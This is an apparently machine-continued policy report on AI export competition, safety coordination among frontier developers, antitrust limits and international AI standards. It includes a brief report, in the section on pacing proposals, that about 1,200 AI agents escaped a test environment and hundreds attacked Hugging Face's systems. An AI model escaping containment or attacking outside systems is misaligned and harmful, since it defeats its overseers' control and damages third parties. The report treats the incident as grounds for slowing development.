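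No large foreign buyer appears to have announced that it dropped an American model because of the order. SBS Star reports that Microsoft was considering using DeepSeek V4, but Microsoft is American, and the Chinese model's low price is enough to explain its interest. Governments had also begun looking for alternatives before the order. Singapore and the UAE, for example, had built national models on Qwen.

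Procurement decisions take longer than three weeks, so the order may have effects that aren't visible yet. A ministry that chose an American supplier in 2025 will not replace it immediately, but it may ask for a local copy of the model in its next contract. GPPi found in August that European governments felt more urgency about reducing their technological dependence than they had when Trump launched the exports programme, though it did not attribute this to the cut-off alone.

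Complete independence is difficult. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop the most advanced AI, according to National Law Review, and more than a third of the national AI projects that build on open models use American ones. South Korea reportedly removed the internet company Naver from its national AI programme because Naver's model relied on components that others had trained. A government that wants to rely on neither country will usually have to accept a weaker model or spend far more.

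### How far behind the Chinese models are

How easily customers can switch depends on how good the alternatives are. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. In July, it found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about six months earlier. That month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on one major programming leaderboard, though a model that leads in programming may be weaker at other tasks.

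A gap of six to eight months matters little for routine work such as summarising documents, but it can matter for hacking. Anthropic regarded Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so an attacker without access had no equal substitute.

During the June cut-off, customers could also choose another American model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were both still available. Opus 4.8 was newer than the Claude model that GLM-5.2 matched, so customers who lost Fable had little reason to choose a Chinese model for its abilities alone. A low price or fear of another cut-off would have been better reasons.

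### Whether government rules help careful sellers

A rule that binds all American developers could remove much of the commercial disadvantage of being cautious. In the two-seller example, neither company could then gain by dropping its condition while the other kept it. After Fable's return, Anthropic asked for strong regulation "applied equally across frontier model developers".

The June order was a poor example of such a rule because it applied to only one company. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5 abroad, although Anthropic found that the model had the ability the government was worried about. On June 18, House members from both parties asked whether Anthropic's rivals should expect similar treatment, as Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post.

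The government soon treated the two companies more alike. It asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). But this was a request to one company, not a rule setting requirements for every developer in advance. Without such a rule, a developer cannot be sure that its rivals will have to take the same precautions.

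Applying the same standard to every developer would not help if the standard were unworkable. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over such a narrow flaw would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government required it of every developer (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). The company has since proposed that developers and governments score each flaw by how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. A rule based on these scores could require the same response from every American company without forcing the withdrawal of a model over a minor flaw.

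Even a well-designed American rule could send foreign customers to Chinese developers. The rule would not bind those developers, and they can offer models that the US government cannot switch off. The market data from June do not show whether this would happen, because the cut-off was short and Chinese models were already popular with the developers who use OpenRouter.

A French company cannot plan for a secret letter that arrives on a Friday evening, as it could for a published rule requiring identity checks. Buyers who fear another such letter may insist on downloadable models or local copies, so safety could suffer even if no customer switched to a Chinese supplier.

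The exports programme would have been a better place to try a common rule. Commerce already requires every consortium to exclude Chinese-controlled members, and it could also have required them to check their customers and monitor for serious misuse. No approved seller would then have lost a sale to another for taking these precautions. Chinese developers could still have offered easier terms, but faster licences and diplomatic help would have offset part of the American sellers' disadvantage.

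## Agreements among competing developers

Developers could agree on a common rule among themselves without waiting for a government to set one. By December 2026 the leading American developers were sharing information about distillation, had signed a safety accord at the White House and were discussing joint limits on how fast they improve their models. None of the published terms cover who may buy a model abroad or what foreign customers may do with it.

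### The Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about distillation that breaks their terms of service (published in Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*). OpenAI confirmed that it took part. Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment.

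AI developers can share details of attacks with each other, as security firms have long done. If Anthropic blocks a network of false accounts and tells nobody, the operators can start again at OpenAI, where no one will recognise them.

This sharing has not stopped competitors from copying models. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Developers may be able to block direct distillation fairly easily, but stopping a competitor from buying other people's conversations with a model is harder (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). One insider claims that Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models when Claude and ChatGPT became harder to access. If so, the Forum's members were not equally well defended.

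The exchange helps each company catch customers who break its rules, but each still decides for itself whom to accept. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all belong to the Forum, yet OpenAI and Google supplied Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, which Anthropic refuses to serve.

### Amodei's three steps

In a July 2026 open letter, 1,224 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" AI, or deliberately controlling how fast it advances. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

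The same month, about 1,200 AI agents, nearly all of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped from a test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. On September 12, Dario Amodei cited this incident and AI's growing ability to speed up AI research when he called for a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps.

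| Step | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's | Each company can do this alone | Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to it, but access is incomplete |
| Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Rivals, with government help where the law stands in the way | Several proposals, no agreed limit |
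| Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones | Governments, including China's | Steps towards a US–China hotline for reporting incidents |

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second could be an agreement that once a model reaches a certain ability, such as hacking into systems unaided, it must pass certain safety tests before its developer goes further. Holland & Knight adds that developers could cap the computing power they use for training, or restrict the use of AI to improve AI.

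These steps all concern how companies build and test models. They would affect exports mainly by delaying the next product, and a developer could follow all of them and still waive its surveillance ban for a foreign ministry.

Evaluators with real access to export contracts could find the private waivers that undermine trust between sellers in the assurance game. Appendix A of Anthropic's safety policy requires a delay only with evidence about competitors, which evaluators at several companies might also supply.

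### How rivals and governments responded

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. Altman also said OpenAI would let independent evaluators in. His promise is better evidence than the endorsements, which committed nobody to slowing down.

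President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", the blogger Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. That reading has some basis, since Amodei wants Washington to seek safety cooperation with China while "holding the line" on export controls.

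On September 29 Trump brought competing developers together to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, promised four layers of control over frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists these as internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

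Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Their absence would greatly weaken an accord about customers, because both companies are large resellers, but it matters less here because this accord is about developers' internal controls.

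### Evaluators inside the companies

Four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November that its models were improving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, at least on well-specified tests. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, arguing competitors could use it to speed up their own research. The company has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), but that access depends on company policy, not law.

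In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered everything it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Competition therefore limits even the step a company can take alone. Contracts with foreign governments are also confidential, so an evaluator who asked to read them would probably meet the same objection.

### Anthropic's training delay

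On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. He said the company wanted to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who have already moved, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

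*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The figure is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

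Both can be right. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, and it may do little to change when dangerous AI arrives. The company bears most of the cost, and the public gains a few days. (The estimate covers timing only, so it leaves out any benefit from better security or alignment.)

Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable, and Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

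| Measure | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research | Estimated delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's medians, and he stresses that the effects of the longer wait are highly uncertain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the same group's model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation.

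Anthropic has lost few sales to the training delay so far, because it released two new models on November 9 and kept selling them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* also points out that outsiders can't check the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. Investors didn't seem worried. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

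Anthropic is also holding back the general release of some newer models until its misuse filters improve, which should affect foreign customers sooner. If the delay lasts, customers who want the strongest model will have a reason to consider other developers.

### Proposals for a common limit

OpenAI answered within hours. Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A lower score generally means a more capable model, so companies would promise not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI better.

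In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but prefer other methods because a developer could manipulate the score. Pachocki himself concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies and leave out progress made after pretraining. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objects more broadly, in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, that nobody can measure the frontier.

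A safety condition on customers, such as "no sales to Chinese-controlled companies", would be easier to define because it requires no test of a model's intelligence. A rival could also detect a breach by finding one prohibited customer. The obstacle is that sellers disagree about whether they want such a condition.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to start their own safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They could use it to discuss customers as well as models, but they have not announced plans to do so.

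### The cryptography statement

On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on OpenAI's website, they said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial models to stop people from using the models to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

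Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) observes that such joint statements are rare. This one is also the closest the two rivals have come to announcing a shared condition on customers, since the new safeguards should apply equally to customers inside and outside the United States.

Cooperation was unusually easy because few customers will pay for the ability to break internet encryption, both companies depend on that encryption themselves, and the US government was closely involved. The statement doesn't show that either company made its restrictions depend on the other's. Google is not a party to it, and the two companies acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States could make similar discoveries.

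### Why competition law gets in the way

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Because it applies only to agreements, a developer may slow down on its own or independently decide to copy a rival's usage policy.

If companies do agree to a restriction, its legality depends on what kind it is. Competitors who simply fix prices, divide up customers or limit output break the law automatically, even if their intentions are good. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, a court weighs its benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a promise to slow development together could count as a limit on output. Developers would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each chose its own release dates.

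In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected a safety defense for an agreement to limit competition. The society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. AI developers would be making much the same argument if they said, to defend an agreement among themselves, that competition forces them to be careless.

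The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some antitrust protection. Courts must weigh a venture's benefits instead of condemning it automatically, and if its members notify the government, anyone who sues them can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. But the law generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their own products. It would therefore help developers who jointly build a better misuse filter, but would do little to protect an agreement to sell only to customers who accept the filter.

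According to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026), Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, while the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that some senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill.

The protection an antitrust waiver offers depends on who grants it. Congress could exempt a defined kind of agreement from all lawsuits under federal competition law. The Justice Department can only say whether it currently intends to sue, so customers could still sue. Either kind of waiver would allow developers to coordinate but not require it, so a company could still stay out if it expected to gain by doing so.

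Officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption for safety work. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that current law leaves enough room for safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern.

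Woodward pointed to a 2014 government statement that companies can generally share technical information about cyberattacks. The statement supports much of the Forum's work on distillation, but it covers technical signs of an attack, not information about prices, output or customers. A list of suspicious accounts is partly customer information, which may be why Anthropic asked Washington in June to clarify the law.

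### An agreement on foreign buyers

If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic jointly refused to serve Chinese-owned companies, a court could treat it as a boycott. Yet American law might be more lenient towards this agreement than towards one to slow AI development. Since 1982 the Sherman Act has not applied to agreements on exports unless they directly and substantially affect commerce inside the United States or harm other American exporters. A slowdown would also affect American customers, whereas a refusal to serve Alibaba's Singapore office might not.

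| Agreement | Risk under US competition law | Effect on foreign customers |
|---|---|---|
| Share technical signs of distillation | Low, if companies leave out prices, output and customers | Helps sellers catch those who break the rules |
| Do safety research together | Moderate; a court weighs benefits and harm | None directly |
| Slow development together | High | New models arrive later |
| Refuse the same foreign customers | Uncertain; lower if the effects stay abroad | Fewer sellers to choose from |
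| Require the same monitoring of all customers | High without a wider joint project | Same conditions from each seller |

An American cloud company that lost resale business because of an export agreement could claim that it was harmed as an exporter, and foreign regulators could apply their own competition laws. The Commerce Department can certify some joint export activities in advance, which greatly reduces the risk of lawsuits at home but gives no protection abroad.

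Competition law also can't explain why OpenAI and Google have not matched Anthropic's ownership ban, since either could have copied it independently.

### Whether agreements protect incumbents

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, objects that pacing would burden new companies with rules that only large, established ones can afford. The article also questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

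*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also fear an exemption would strengthen the largest developers.

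Amodei can reply that he wants a law binding every American frontier developer, as well as self-regulation. He also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm and would let states go further than Congress. A cap on capability would hurt the leading developer most, because its rivals could catch up while it waited. Costly audits would instead help the leader if they also applied to small companies, so the details of the rule matter more than its supporters' motives.

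The critics have a stronger case against private agreements about customers. Rivals who meet to decide whom to refuse can easily go on to discuss what to charge everyone else. A customer with good reason to reject monitoring, such as a hospital with confidential records, would also have no other developer to buy from. A public rule would at least let the hospital object before the decision was made.

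### Sellers outside the agreement

None of these agreements includes a Chinese developer, and foreign customers already have reasons to consider one. Pinterest and Airbnb have experimented with Chinese models partly because the models cost less to run, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Companies that hold back together face the same losses to developers outside their group.

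The two-seller example shows when the group should keep its conditions despite losing sales. Suppose an outsider without conditions takes some of both companies' sales, and they could win everything back by dropping their own conditions. Where harm adds up, the outsider does 20 in harm to each company whatever they do. Each company gets 25 minus its lost sales if both keep their conditions, and −10 if both drop them, so the agreement is worth keeping until the outsider has taken 35 of each company's original 45 in sales.

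Where one lax seller is enough to cause the full harm, the agreement is worthless as soon as the outsider appears.

If American developers agreed not to sell AI for surveillance, the main effect would be to shift sales to Chinese developers, whose models are already good enough for much of that work. An agreement to withhold the most advanced hacking abilities could achieve more, but only until Chinese developers caught up, and Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably a deal with China.

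## Bargaining over international AI standards

A country's rules for its own market can apply to sellers that would never join an agreement among American developers. Suppose Brazil required every supplier of advanced AI, American or Chinese, to monitor for serious misuse. A Brazilian customer who disliked monitoring could no longer legally avoid it by switching suppliers. If many countries adopted the same technical standard (an agreed specification or procedure that inspectors can check products or organisations against), a careful seller would have this protection against less careful competitors in all of them.

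The standard also has to cover the relevant risk. An accuracy standard, for example, won't stop a ministry from using a model to track journalists.

### Why governments struggle to agree

Suppose, again using invented figures, that the United States and the EU each gain 20 if they keep separate standards. If both adopt the European standard, the EU gains 60 and the United States 40. The EU gains more because its companies already comply and its officials interpret the rules. If both adopt the American standard, the United States gains 60 and the EU 40. Both sides prefer either common standard to separate ones, and neither would abandon a common standard once both had adopted it, but each wants the other to adopt its own. Game theorists call this a "battle of the sexes".

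The political scientist Stephen Krasner found this kind of conflict in global communications. States mostly disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where one side can gain only if another loses. Their relative power helped decide the result. They created common rules for the radio spectrum, which no state could settle alone, but the rules changed as power shifted. They created no common rules for satellite observation of the Earth, where a few states held most of the power and states did not agree on principles.

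A government can try to win by moving first. If the EU passes a law it cannot easily repeal, the United States gets 40 by adopting the EU standard and 20 by keeping its own. A government can also threaten the other side. If the United States imposes a tariff that reduces the EU's gain from keeping its own standard by 25, the EU gets 35 instead of 60, which is less than the 40 it would get from the American standard.

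Agreement can take years even when both sides want it. David and Monroe (1994), in *Standards development strategies under incomplete information*, ask why standards committees are so slow, and whether the "battle of the sexes" game is really a "revelation game". If each side hides how badly it needs a deal, holding out is one way to learn what the other will accept.

Safety standards need inspectors and penalties as well as agreement, because a government that quietly lets its AI companies ignore a standard may win them customers while much of the harm falls on people elsewhere. States have little reason to cheat on radio frequency agreements, by contrast, because they would suffer interference themselves.

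### The Brussels effect

The EU can sometimes spread its rules without negotiation. When a large market sets strict rules, multinational companies may follow them everywhere (a de facto "Brussels effect"), and other governments may copy them into law (a de jure effect). The idea comes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) used it to forecast the influence of the EU's AI Act while the Act was still a draft.

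They expected companies to apply European rules abroad under five conditions: the EU market is large and multinational companies serve it; EU rules are stricter than other countries'; EU officials can write and enforce workable rules; few customers leave because of the resulting changes in price or quality; and selling two versions of a product costs more than selling one.

The last condition matters most for safety requirements. Suppose a company would earn 90 outside Europe from a version that complies with EU law, and 100 from an unrestricted version. If maintaining the unrestricted version as well costs 20, the company does better by selling the compliant one everywhere. If it costs 2, the company will sell both.

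If European rules require a developer to change how it trains a model, training a second version for other markets would be expensive. Changing a contract or switching off a filter for one country is cheap. European rules are therefore likely to spread more easily when they affect the model itself than when they affect what a seller requires of its customers.

| Forecast in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
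|---|---|
| Companies will probably apply some rules for foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) worldwide, if the Act covers them | The Act covers them, but leading developers already had safety frameworks |
| Bans on particular uses will probably have little effect abroad | OpenAI's worldwide policy closely matches one European ban |
| Rules for AI in products such as medical devices will probably spread | Untested, because the EU has delayed them |
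| Some companies will label AI-generated content worldwide | Too early to tell, because the EU rules took effect in August 2026 |
| Some governments will copy the EU, but the US federal government probably won't | Some American states have similar rules for frontier developers; Washington opposes many European technology laws |
| A "Washington effect" is unlikely | One US order led to a stricter filter worldwide |

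*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained in July how its safety work matches the European rules. The evidence on foundation models is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published safety frameworks before those rules applied. The EU partly wrote down what the companies were already doing, which at least makes it harder for them to stop.

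OpenAI's ban on inferring people's emotions at work or in education is better evidence of European influence on the conditions a company sets for its customers. Siegmann and Anderljung could not have predicted this case, because the draft they studied only required companies to tell people when a system was detecting their emotions. The ban also conflicts with the idea that companies will vary conditions by country when doing so is cheap. Probably few customers want to use OpenAI's models this way, so the company loses little by forbidding it everywhere.

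The forecast about Washington was reasonable for legislation, but it left out the possibility that the US government would act by secret letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad, so the EU asked 13 independent experts to draft a code explaining how to meet them. Developers, researchers and campaign groups commented on the drafts. The code was due on May 2, 2025 (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*), but did not appear until July 10. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

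The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Their developers must write a safety framework, identify risks of large-scale harm and work out how that harm could happen, as the law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) explains. The code mentions filtering requests and limiting access to vetted users as possible safeguards, but developers can choose others.

Signing the EU code of practice is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a developer that refuses to sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

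| Developer | Decision | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | The code supports transparency, safety and accountability |
| Google | Signed | Parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences |
| xAI | Signed only the safety chapter | Other parts are "profoundly detrimental to innovation" |
| Meta | Refused | The code creates legal uncertainty and goes beyond the Act |

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. No major Chinese developer is on the list. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI accepted that part of the code promotes safety but criticized the copyright rules as overreach. A developer may therefore refuse to sign the whole code without objecting to its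 safety duties.

Since enforcement began in August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a company sold at Anthropic's third-quarter rate for a full year, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion, far more than Anthropic said it would lose by refusing Chinese-owned customers.

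The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer additional questions about their safety duties. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its work (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, 2026).

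The EU AI Office's enforcement powers protect careful sellers only if it applies them to every developer that offers models in Europe. A Chinese developer that offers an advanced model there has the same safety duties as OpenAI, even if customers can download the model for free. If the AI Office pursued only companies with a large European presence because they are easier to fine, it would raise careful sellers' costs without affecting their competitors.

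The Act does much less to limit what a seller may do for a foreign government. It addresses dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and threats to fundamental rights, but it doesn't specify which governments a developer must refuse to supply. A chatbot that OpenAI adapted solely for officials in Abu Dhabi would probably fall outside the Act, unless someone used it or its answers in the EU.

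The Act also excludes systems that companies sell exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that many other countries have similar exceptions and that governments often regulate defence AI through unpublished rules. A dispute like Microsoft's with Unit 8200 could therefore arise even under a government that regulates civilian AI strictly.

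### Other standards and proposals

Several other negotiations could produce common rules, but none of them yet imposes conditions that a seller must apply to foreign customers generally.

| Negotiation | Who bargains | Safety content | Does it bind sellers towards foreign customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European technical standards | European standards bodies and company experts | Risk management, human oversight, accuracy and security of high-risk systems | Only for products the Act covers, once those rules apply |
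| ISO/IEC 42001 | National standards bodies worldwide | Procedures for managing AI risks inside an organisation | No, unless a law or contract requires it |
| Hiroshima framework | G7 governments, with help from the OECD | Public reports on testing, security and misuse | No |
| CAISI's work | US officials, with developers | Tests of dangerous abilities and guidance on security | No |
| China's proposals | China and governments that join its new organisation | General calls for risk assessment and cooperation | No |

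The European standards are meant to turn vague legal duties into specific instructions. For example, the EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI hiring systems, and a standard can specify what the overseer must be able to see and stop. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the law.

The two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed the original April 2025 deadline for the AI Act's standards. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because of this delay. The delay may also weaken European influence abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the Act's checks on high-risk products might become its most important export, but other countries cannot copy the full set of standards until it is finished.

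The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and correct failures. Independent auditors can certify that a company follows these procedures, and Anthropic received a certificate in January 2025. But the standard does not set a minimum level of safety for a model, and a certified company can still exempt a government from its ban on using its models for surveillance.

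European experts are writing a quality-management standard for the AI Act that is separate from ISO/IEC 42001. The ISO/IEC standard starts from an organisation's own objectives, while the Act starts from risks to people's health, safety and rights. A company that sells worldwide might prefer a single certificate, but this difference gives European regulators a reason to insist on their own standard.

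The Hiroshima framework grew out of talks that the G7 began in 2023, which produced a voluntary code on matters such as testing for biological threats and protecting systems from hackers. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) cites Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser, who said that the code drew heavily on promises that AI companies had already made to the Biden administration.

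Companies report on their own practices under the framework. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's testing and monitoring, and its ban on using its tools for political campaigning. Because the ban is public, journalists and customers can check whether it is followed, but OpenAI could drop it without breaking the framework's rules. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is piloting a second version of the framework.

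The US government has an unusual position in these talks because CAISI both tests models and defends American sellers. The centre was the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Kraus reports that its new duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI can still improve a standard by showing which tests work, but a foreign regulator has reason to ask whether its advice also serves American exporters.

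China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and GPPi reports that it has since launched. China's accompanying plan called for safety cooperation, but also for open-source AI and more help for developing countries. These aims could benefit both those countries and Chinese exporters. A strict worldwide rule on downloadable models would hurt Chinese developers most, so China has a commercial reason to oppose one.

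Each side suspects the other of using standards to win customers. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) argues that Washington is exporting its security standards along with its chips and models. This fairly describes one aim of the exports programme, although those standards mostly concern cybersecurity.

### From safety to prosperity

International statements about AI have moved away from safety since 2024. Kraus found that the G7's 2025 statement on AI, which was about prosperity, never used the word "safety". The leaders also dropped the subjects of deepfake fraud and biological threats, though they did mention strain on power grids and the danger of leaving people behind.

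The AI summits changed in a similar way. Britain called the first one, in 2023, the AI Safety Summit. France held an AI Action Summit in February 2025. There, the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

The declaration from India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 called for secure and trustworthy AI but relied on voluntary measures. More than 80 governments endorsed it, including those of the United States and China. Developers promised to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. In Seoul less than two years earlier, they had promised not to release models whose risks they could not keep tolerable.

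Counting how often official statements mention safety can show what leaders wanted to emphasise, but it is a poor measure of what companies have to do. The early summit texts mentioned safety repeatedly but were not binding, while the EU began enforcing its safety duties a year after the G7 issued a statement that omitted the word. A change of name can also be misleading. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias from its work, but the institute continued to test models for dangerous abilities.

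A word count also cannot explain why governments changed their minds. Kraus considers the Trump administration a major cause, but the change in France began earlier. In 2022, France proposed bringing general-purpose models into the AI Act. In late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them, and argued that European companies needed room to compete worldwide.

By then France wanted to protect Mistral. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". This is some of the best evidence in these negotiations that commercial ambition weakened a government's support for safety rules. The final Act still included binding duties for these models despite France's opposition, and Mistral signed the code.

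### Certifying whole countries

A more ambitious proposal would make access to foreign markets depend on safety. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country had adopted minimum safety rules and could enforce them. National regulators would continue to inspect their own developers, while small countries could ask the organisation to inspect theirs.

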